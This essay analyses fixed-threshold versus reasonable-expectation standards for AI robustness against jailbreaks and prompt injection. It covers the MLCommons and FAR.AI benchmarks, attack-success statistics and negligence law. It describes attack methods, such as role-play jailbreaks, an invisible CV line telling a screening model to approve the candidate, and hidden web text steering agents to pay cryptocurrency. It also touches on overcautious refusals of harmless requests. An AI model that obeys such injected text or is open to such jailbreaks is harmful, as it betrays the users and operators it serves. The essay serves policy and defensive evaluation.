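# Fixed test thresholds and reasonable-expectation standards for the adversarial robustness of AI models

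## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the two ways to set a standard

The adversarial robustness of an AI model is its ability to keep behaving as its developer intends when someone tries to make it misbehave. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, two kinds of attack matter most. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the model act against the user or operator it works for.

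Nobody has a complete defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection, so regulators, courts and buyers have to decide how much resistance is enough. One approach is a fixed threshold, which consists of a test and a pass mark. The other is a reasonable-expectation standard, which requires a model to be as resistant as one could reasonably expect, given the attacks and defences known at the time.

### Who attacks, and who can prevent it

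Suppose a school runs a homework tutor built on a language model. The tutor should explain methods but refuse to give finished answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key, and the tutor writes the play with the answers in it. The pupil has jailbroken the tutor by putting the request in an invented setting. More serious jailbreaks often use the same trick, for example to get instructions for malware.

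*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker here as the user, who works against the intent of the model's designer. The people harmed are usually people who never used the model. The developer and whoever runs the service have to prevent the attack, since the user wants it to succeed.

In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user through text that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has put a line of invisible text in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model reads the line along with everything else and approves the CV. The recruiter did nothing wrong, and the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

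Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. Database software once had a similar flaw, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input only as data. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a comparable fix.

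Attacks on models can do more harm as companies give models tools and let them act as agents. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments.

A developer can train a model to give less weight to instructions in outside content, but whoever builds the system around the model can protect it more effectively by limiting what it may do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, so that an assistant reading emails from strangers cannot use tools the operator would not give to strangers. Such limits can also fail. At a trade conference, the security researcher Ariel Fogel described attacks that went faster because the commands the hijacked agent needed were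 already on the approved list (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### The model and the deployed system

The public rarely uses a model without added safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model itself and later review of usage as further layers of protection.

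A favourable verdict on Fable 5 therefore would not apply to Mythos 5, even though both use the same underlying model. A verdict on that model alone would also be weak evidence about either product. A model that is easy to manipulate may sit behind filters that catch most of its failures. A model that resists 99% of prompt injections may be safe enough for summarising articles but unsafe with access to a bank account.

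Systems also change after testing. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that companies update closed models without notice, so outsiders often cannot tell which version a result describes. A standard has to specify whether it certifies the model, the whole system, or one dated version of that system.

### Counting successful attacks

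The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published jailbreak rates generally count tasks, meaning that researchers report the fraction of a list of harmful requests they got answered, often after many tries at each.

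A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on what counts as an answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and put them to three small open models. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when another model graded the replies for how specific and convincing they were. Many of the replies from one of the three models merely translated the request back into English.

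The number of tries matters just as much. If a single try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first had 392 responses per request to pick from, and the second had one.

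Nguyen and colleagues show the effect without a jailbreak. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. When they sent each request once, their stricter grader judged none of the replies harmful, but when they sent each one 100 times, it judged at least one reply harmful for half of the requests. A developer's reported success rate is therefore incomplete without the number of tries.

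The formula is only a first approximation, because real attempts are not independent and do not share one value of p. The same average success rate of 1% per try can lead to very different results over 100 tries. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once. If one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do, only 1% will. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of success as varying from request to request.

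Attackers also learn from failed attempts, but the benefit is limited. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) examined automated attacks that rewrite their prompt after each refusal. With one method, 247 of the 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and by the third step further rewriting added little. An operator who notices a run of failed attempts can also close the account before the hundredth try.

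The right count depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a single piece of dangerous information needs only one success in a hundred attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) accepts a count in which any success is enough for that case, but proposes a stricter one, in which every attempt must succeed, to measure an attack's reliability. In prompt injection, if 10,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction that works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them with one attempt on each.

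### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that its author fixed in advance, without observing how the tested system responds. A published list of jailbreak prompts is static for every model tested on it later, even if people carefully tuned the prompts against earlier models. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence or the system's answers. Nasr and colleagues further require that attackers change their strategy to counter the particular defence and devote substantial resources to doing so.

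Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than static ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The team assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a regulator cannot infer from the result what an ordinary criminal could have managed. But the result does mean that a low success rate for a static attack is not enough to show that a defence would withstand an adaptive one.

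### A rule in advance, or a judgment on the circumstances

Traffic law uses both kinds of standard. A speed limit is fixed in advance, and drivers can check their speed against it on the speedometer, but it stays the same when the road is icy. What counts as reasonable care depends on road conditions, but a driver may learn only afterwards, from a court, what it required.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator requires models to block at least 99% of a published set of 1,000 attack prompts. In March, a model passes by blocking 99.5% of them. In September, a researcher devises a new method and within an afternoon uses it to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

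The model met the fixed threshold in March and still meets it in September. None of the 1,000 prompts uses the new method, so rerunning the test would give much the same score. The regulator can add the method to the test, and the model may then fail the revised version. That would matter for a model already on sale only if the rule requires retesting.

Under a reasonable-expectation standard, the March score is evidence of compliance but does not settle the question. If the September method is a small variation on a technique that researchers published in January, and competing models already withstood it in March, then the model already fell short when it passed the test, and the researcher only revealed this. If the idea was new and every comparable model fell to it within the week, then the model complied in March, and the break alone does not put it in breach in September. Reasonable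 expectations will change as the method becomes known. If competitors ship a fix in October and this developer has done nothing by December, the unchanged model no longer complies.

Under a stricter variant, the model passes only if it withstands what attackers can achieve at the time, whatever care its maker took. By that standard, the model fails from the September afternoon onward. March is harder to judge because the method would have worked then too, but nobody had found it. The drafters would have to say whether an undiscovered attack counts as something attackers "can" do. Existing law includes both approaches, since negligence depends on the maker's conduct and product liability depends more on the product.

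A judgment tied to circumstances can also become more lenient with time. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that rates each one partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available. In one of its worked examples, a hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw from 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

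### What depends on the verdict

The choice of standard can determine whether a model stays on the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, one narrow jailbreak prompted the order, and the jailbreak exposed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

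That account comes from Anthropic, which lost its market under the order. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) also reported that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. There was no pass mark or published list of relevant circumstances that anyone could check the order against.

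Buyers, insurers and courts assess a system's robustness at different times. A hospital or ministry buying an AI system wants an answer before it signs, and a test score is easy to write into a contract. An insurer needs an answer when it sets the premium, and may need another when a customer claims for a loss, to decide whether the customer kept up the agreed precautions. A court decides after the harm has happened. If a statute treats the March pass as a safe harbour, which shields a developer who meets stated conditions, someone harmed in September may recover nothing from that developer. If the pass is only evidence, the developer still has to explain what it did about attacks that were not in the test.

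## The case for a fixed test with a pass mark

A developer that has to pass a fixed test can find out before release whether its model complies. It can run the test, fix whatever fails and run it again, and if the pass mark is 99%, it knows that 99.2% is enough. Under a reasonable-expectation standard, a court may decide two years later that a careful developer would have done more. A company that can lose its market or have to pay damages for failing to meet a requirement has a fair claim to know in advance what the requirement is.

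A fixed test also helps buyers, because it is the same for every product. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, published such a test in July 2026. According to its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its previous version. Such a comparison can show buyers that a product has improved, but not whether it is better than a competitor's.

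Companies also disagree about which weaknesses matter. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that when his team reported similar universal jailbreaks to different developers, one treated the report as an emergency and another said the problem was not on its roadmap. A court that asks what a reasonable developer would have done would probably hear expert witnesses defend both responses. Under a fixed test with a 99% pass mark, if a model scores 97%, the two sides can still argue about whether the tester ran the test correctly, but not about how much resistance is enough.

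The cost of proving compliance matters most to small firms. A company of ten people cannot match the thousands of hours of testing that Fable 5 had before release, but it can pay to run a test that someone else wrote.

A floor also helps against attackers who try another model when one refuses them. FAR.AI's launch post argues that the security of the whole market therefore depends on the weakest model within reach. If three of four models resist a would-be bomb maker, he can still use the fourth until it is brought up to their level, even if the best model gets stronger. The floor only works if it covers every model the attacker can reach, and FAR.AI left open-weight models out of its first test. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's filters, and Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

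### When a rule is worth its cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice in economic terms. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court works out what a standard requires afterwards, and until then everyone who wants to comply has to predict its decision. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to apply.

It follows that a rule pays off when enough cases share the cost of writing it. The number of cases has to exceed

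(extra cost of writing the rule) / (saving per case from having the rule)

Suppose that designing a jailbreak test costs $2 million more than drafting a sentence that requires reasonable resistance, but that assessing one model costs $10,000 with the test and $210,000 with lawyers and expert witnesses. The test saves $200,000 per model, so it recovers its extra design cost after ten models. These numbers are invented, but they show why Kaplow put so much weight on how often a law is applied. Lawsuits are only a small part of that total, because developers also have to work out what the law requires each time they prepare a release.

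Cases of this kind are now frequent. By November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, listed results for 54 models on each of its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The cases are more alike for some harms than for others. A request for help with a chemical weapon poses much the same problem for any general chatbot, so one test can cover them all. Prompt injection varies far more, because the likely attackers and the possible damage depend on what each agent is allowed to do. The economic argument is therefore stronger for severe misuse of general models than for the hijacking of agents, and neither of the two tests described below covers agents.

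Kaplow's comparison also depends on the rule lasting. If new attack methods force lawmakers to rewrite it every year, the effort of writing each version is spread over only one year's cases.

### MLCommons: the same requests with and without a jailbreak

MLCommons, an industry consortium that grew out of benchmarks for computing speed, has developed a jailbreak test in stages since 2025. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's first complete run, on eight open-weight systems.

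The team began with 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. They favoured requests that most of 12 trial systems had handled safely but at least two had not, so that a jailbreak would have some resistance to overcome. They sent each request unaltered to every system, then rewrote the requests using known jailbreak methods from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and sent those versions too. All the attacks were static, with one message and one reply.

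An automated judge scored each reply on two scales from 0 to 2. One measured whether the reply treated the harmful act as acceptable, and the other whether it gave information that would materially help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either scale made the reply unsafe. The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies to attacked requests

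Across the eight systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Violent crime had the largest gap, 15.11 points, because the systems had almost always refused the plain requests. Three of the 192 replies to those plain requests were unsafe (1.56%), so one more would have raised the rate by a third.

MLCommons keeps the attacks secret but publishes the categories of attack, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. Developers therefore still know the requirement in advance, much as a learner driver knows the syllabus but not the route of the test. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to the test, but it also makes a bad grade harder to contest, since only authorised reviewers can see the evidence.

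A developer might well have contested one result from the first run. Maple and colleagues had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, to generate one of the attacks, and then tested the same model, which may have exaggerated its gap. They found the overlap afterwards and calculated that it was too small to change the model's grade. A fixed test therefore reduces expert disputes but does not eliminate them, and a regulator would need a procedure for handling such mistakes.

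**Systems that did better under attack**

Three of the five larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may be robust, but Maple and colleagues list other explanations. A system may have answered harmlessly because it failed to understand a request in code. The judge may have failed to decode a harmful reply. Or the system may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused regardless of what it asked for. The results do not show which of these happened.

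The explanations have very different consequences for a regulator. A system that was too weak to decode a request may comply with that request once its developer makes the system more capable. A system that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may also refuse to help a novelist write an innocent scene through role-play. Maple and colleagues observe that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

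A pass mark for refusals therefore needs to be paired with one for usefulness. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that credits models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. Safeguards do affect harmless requests in practice. Gleave reports that when asked how sake ferments, Fable 5 treated it as a biology question and handed it to a less capable model.

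**Turning the gap into a pass mark**

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), which introduced version 0.5 of the benchmark, suggests that before releasing a system, an organisation set a maximum gap between its safety scores with and without attacks for each category of harm. Used alone, such a limit could favour the less safe system. Suppose system A replies safely to 99% of plain requests and 91% of attacked ones, while system B replies safely to 70% and 68%. A five-point limit would fail A, which has a gap of eight points, and pass B, which has a gap of two, although B gives unsafe replies far more often in both conditions.

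MLCommons avoids this by grading each system twice, once on plain requests and once under attack. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute threshold of at most 0.1% unsafe replies. The other grades depend on how a system's rate of unsafe replies compares with that of a fixed reference system. A system is graded Very Good if its rate is at most half the reference's and Poor if it is at least three times the reference's.

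Comparison with a reference helps because the judge makes many mistakes. When the team compared its verdicts with human labels, the judge had accepted 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. The 37.9% rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of replies even if every reply were safe, and it flagged only 18.65% under attack. The replies with human labels were probably harder to judge than average, so the judge's error rate on the benchmark itself is unknown.

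Maple and colleagues accept that the absolute rates are imprecise and rely on comparing systems to cancel out errors that affect them all equally. They add that some errors may vary with the system or the attack and so would not cancel out. A fixed threshold with legal force would need a better judge than this one, or human review of results close to the pass mark.

Results from different versions are not comparable either. MLCommons tested 39 models with version 0.5, and none did as well under attack as on plain requests. The average gap for text systems fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but this does not show that models improved, because MLCommons had changed the systems, the requests, the attacks and the judge. Results are repeatable only within a version, so a regulator tracking progress over several years would have to keep running the old version alongside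 the new one.

### FAR.AI: a floor for severe misuse

FAR.AI built its test around universal jailbreaks because an attacker with a single reliable method can use it to ask the model question after question. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the test together with the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, and applies the test to the flagship models that four companies offered in July 2026.

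They first broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a fictitious technical manual with gaps for the model to fill in. Another 21 add pressure or context, such as giving the model a persona or claiming false authority. Another 17 disguise the content, for example by encoding it, and 6 are follow-up messages. According to Gleave, few of these components work alone, but they can be effective in combination. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

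The team assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, assembled another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions with no stated intent and half openly malicious.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the test had three stages for each model and domain:

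1. Each combination faced 8 requests and went on if it succeeded on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 other requests and needed at least 12 successes.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, which is 54.

The four models fell into two groups.

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
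|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. None was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where filters stopped most requests before they reached the model. The two developers could evidently protect a domain but had not done the same for the others.

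Repeating the test on successive versions also showed where one product had changed. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for the newer Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four domains.

**Costs**

The average cost is the total cost of the search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total of roughly $3,700 for the random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals leave out the far larger effort of designing the test, but they support the claim that a small firm could afford to take it. Passing the test would probably be harder, since FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences.

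The price of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's launch post gives $24 for cyber attacks with Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak. That attacker would pay about $206 by screening candidates cheaply and then confirming the promising ones, or about $954 without the screening. All of these figures assume access to FAR.AI's tools. The models ranked in the same order under every method the team used, so the prices are more reliable for ranking models than for setting a pass mark in dollars.

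**Errors in the grading**

An automated grader used three scores to judge whether an attack had succeeded. They measured whether the reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and whether it contained enough of the harmful content that the team had listed for that request. Timm and colleagues compared the grader's results with human labels for 600 replies. The grader had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

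The grader's misses make the developers' results look better. If it missed the same share of successes everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the test to record 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the real successes, and at that rate even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67% and not count as universal. The misses must be uneven, since the test recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the table shows, and the zeros in biology are weaker evidence of robustness than the zeros in other areas.

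**What failing and passing mean**

Timm and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a failure than from a pass. They argue that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, because other developers already use publicly described defences that would have stopped the attacks. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the test leaves out many jailbreaks, including adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks need a search against the live model for each target, which would have been too expensive across so many combinations. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected systems, which is a long time but well within the means of a serious attacker.

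The claim about failure is well supported, although nobody checked whether the instructions in the replies would work. The grader checked that replies were detailed and relevant. An older study that Gleave cites found jailbreaks could make a model's answers up to 92% less accurate, but newer research suggests this loss has almost disappeared in the most capable models. A failed test therefore proves that the safeguards let harmful answers through, but it doesn't establish how useful those answers would have been.

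The Minimal Standard also relies less on numbers than the test does. It calls for "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or readily discoverable version of the listed jailbreaks works reliably. Lawyers could argue at length about what "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" mean. The justification for the floor is that competitors already meet it, which courts also consider when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. In effect, FAR.AI has judged once, in advance and for all developers, what could reasonably be expected in July 2026, and has written a test to match. Kaplow argues that making such a judgment once costs less than repeating it in every dispute.

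Governments could use such a minimum standard without passing a new law. FAR.AI suggests making it a requirement in public procurement, where an official with no expertise in jailbreaks could check a test result before signing a contract.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate per attempt were p, the probability of such a clean result would be

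(1 − p)^300

If attacks on a model succeed at least 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts will all fail at most about 4.9% of the time. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. In general, n attempts without a success put the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000. A regulator may need these tighter bounds, since an attacker who can try hundreds of times will often succeed even at 1% per try. If the rules allow one success, the tester needs about 470 attempts instead of 300 to support the 1% bound.

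MLCommons' top grade requires a lower rate of unsafe replies than its test can establish. To be graded Excellent on plain requests, a system must give unsafe replies at most 0.1% of the time. One unsafe reply to the 264 requests is already 0.38%, so a system must give none to earn the grade. But giving none only shows that its rate is below about 1.1%.

The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. If a tester writes ten versions each of 30 requests, and all ten versions of a request always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts count as only 30, and the bound rises from 1% to about 10%. Both tests reuse requests. MLCommons applies all its attacks to the same 24 requests in each category, and Timm and colleagues correct their cost estimates for near-duplicate jailbreaks.

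Grading errors also matter. If a grader misses 23.6% of successes, 300 attempts with no reported success support an upper bound of about 1.3% on the attack success rate, rather than 1%. False alarms can do more damage to a rule that tolerates no successes. A grader that wrongly flags 2.3% of failed attacks would report about seven successes in 300 attempts on a model that resisted every attack. FAR.AI's test is much less sensitive to such mistakes, because a combination needs 54 successes out of 72 before it counts against the model.

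Most importantly, the bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 among 1,000 random combinations, which puts the share of universal jailbreaks among such combinations below about 0.3%. The estimate of more than $14,000 comes from converting this bound into a price. However, 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the result is compatible with a very large number of universal jailbreaks that the search did not draw. The test gives no bound for attacks built from other components or for adaptive attacks. The 500 expert combinations are a useful check, but they are not a random sample, so they don't support such a bound either.

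### Are pass marks arbitrary?

No scientific finding makes 75% the right cutoff for calling a jailbreak universal, and a developer that misses a pass mark by half a point can fairly complain that it would have passed with a slightly different number. Many laws draw similarly arbitrary lines. A driver does not suddenly become dangerous at the legal blood alcohol limit, but police can enforce the limit at the roadside, and it takes many dangerous drivers off the road.

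The reply is stronger for a floor than for a mark meant to certify safety. A safety mark has to be set where safety begins, and nobody knows how to find that point. A floor only has to fall between the products that are acceptable and those that plainly are not, and in July 2026 the gap between them was wide. When Timm and colleagues recalculated their costs with definitions of universal from 60% to 90%, the order of the models did not change, and they found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at any setting. A regulator could have chosen any number in that range without changing which models stood out as weak.

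The choice of pass mark matters more when scores lie close to it. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figure for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. With a limit of 6%, the model would pass the chemical test and fail the biological one. It would fail both with a limit of 5% and pass both with a limit of 7%. If each figure came from 1,000 independent attempts, sampling error alone could move it by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

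Regulators can reduce luck by retesting borderline models on fresh requests, or by requiring models to beat the pass mark by more than the margin of error. These measures don't resolve the objection to the pass mark itself, but developers can make that objection when the regulator sets the mark, and the regulator's answer then applies to all of them.

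## The case for judging by what attackers can do at the time

The case for a standard that changes with attackers' methods rests mainly on two facts. First, attackers in September can use methods that testers didn't know about in March, so a model's success against March's attacks does little for someone harmed in September. Second, the developer usually runs the model on its own servers and could have changed it at any point in between.

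Supporters of a moving standard differ on what it should require. Some want a system to withstand the strongest possible attacker. Others specify an attacker's skill, time and access, and ask whether the system withstands that attacker today. Still others ask whether the developer took the care a reasonable company would have taken.

### Three standards and a new attack

Security researchers tend to assume the strongest attacker. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the enemy knows how a cipher works but not the key, because a defence that depends on the enemy's ignorance fails once the enemy learns how it works. Nasr and colleagues similarly gave their attackers ample computing power. By this standard, a universal jailbreak published in September shows that the model was never secure and that passing it in March was a mistake.

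That is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor legal requirement, because no current model would meet it. The security expert Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The standard can still help people decide whether to use a model in a given system. David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

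Evaluators need something they can measure, so they specify the attacker. In a prompt injection benchmark cited in Schneier's post, attackers with one attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.0% and 20.0% of the time, respectively. If a regulator limited the attack success rate to 5%, both models would pass when attackers had one attempt, but only Opus 5 would pass when they had 15.

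The evaluator also has to test at the stated number of attempts, because a success rate calculated from the single-attempt rate can be badly wrong. If attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, almost twice the measured rate. When someone publishes a new attack, the evaluator adds it to the specified attacker's methods and tests again. The result doesn't depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the attack.

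Tort law lets people who have suffered harm sue those responsible. Its most general rule, negligence, requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence should be the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable, because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. After a new attack, a court would ask whether the developer should have anticipated it and how well the developer responded after learning of it.

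| Standard | Who tends to favour it | What follows when someone publishes a new attack that works |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker | Security researchers | The system fails, and was insecure all along. Operators should not use it where a successful attack would be intolerable. |
| Stated attacker | Evaluators | The evaluator tests again with the new method. The system fails if the specified attacker now succeeds too often. |
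| Reasonable care | Tort lawyers | A court asks whether the developer should have foreseen the attack and whether it responded in time. |

A model can therefore fail the stated-attacker standard even though its developer meets the standard of reasonable care. Conversely, if nobody happens to attack a careless developer's model, the developer will not face a negligence claim, because only someone who has suffered harm can sue.

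### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The best-known account of reasonable care comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that its owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

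B < P × L

When a precaution reduces the risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a monitor that watches for misuse costs a developer $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $5 million a year to $1 million. The monitor prevents $4 million of expected loss for $2 million, so a developer that doesn't use it is negligent.

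Now suppose a second monitor would cost another $1.5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of $100 million in damage from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent only $0.5 million of expected loss a year, so reasonable care permits the developer to leave it out, even though the resulting system would fail the strongest-attacker standard.

The duty changes when attackers improve, even if the law stays the same. Suppose a new jailbreak gets past the first monitor and raises the chance of a $100 million loss from 1% to 4%. If an updated classifier costing $1 million a year would bring the chance back to 1%, it would prevent $3 million of expected loss. A developer that met the standard in August would fall below it if it took longer than reasonably necessary to install the update.

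The burden also includes what users lose. A monitor that refuses harmless requests worth $3 million a year to users has a total burden of $5 million, more than the $4 million of harm it prevents. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence over strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model causes but doesn't collect all the benefits, so it may hold back a model that does more good than harm.

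The formula's weak point is the probability. The monitor in the example is worth its price only if it cuts the yearly chance of the loss by at least two percentage points, and nobody can estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe that precisely. Courts seldom do the arithmetic. Instead they weigh likelihood, severity and burden, and expert witnesses argue about each. Attack tests help because a measured success rate is better evidence of likelihood than an expert's impression.

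### Industry custom as a defence

A developer may reply that it did what every other developer does. Hand rejected that argument in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had each lost a barge of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Only one company routinely supplied its tugs with receivers, but Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the decision depended on how little a receiver cost compared with the cargo.

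The same reasoning would apply to a cheap filter that only one AI developer uses. The others could not defend themselves by arguing that most developers don't use it, and the claimant's best evidence that the filter is affordable and works would be that one developer's use of it.

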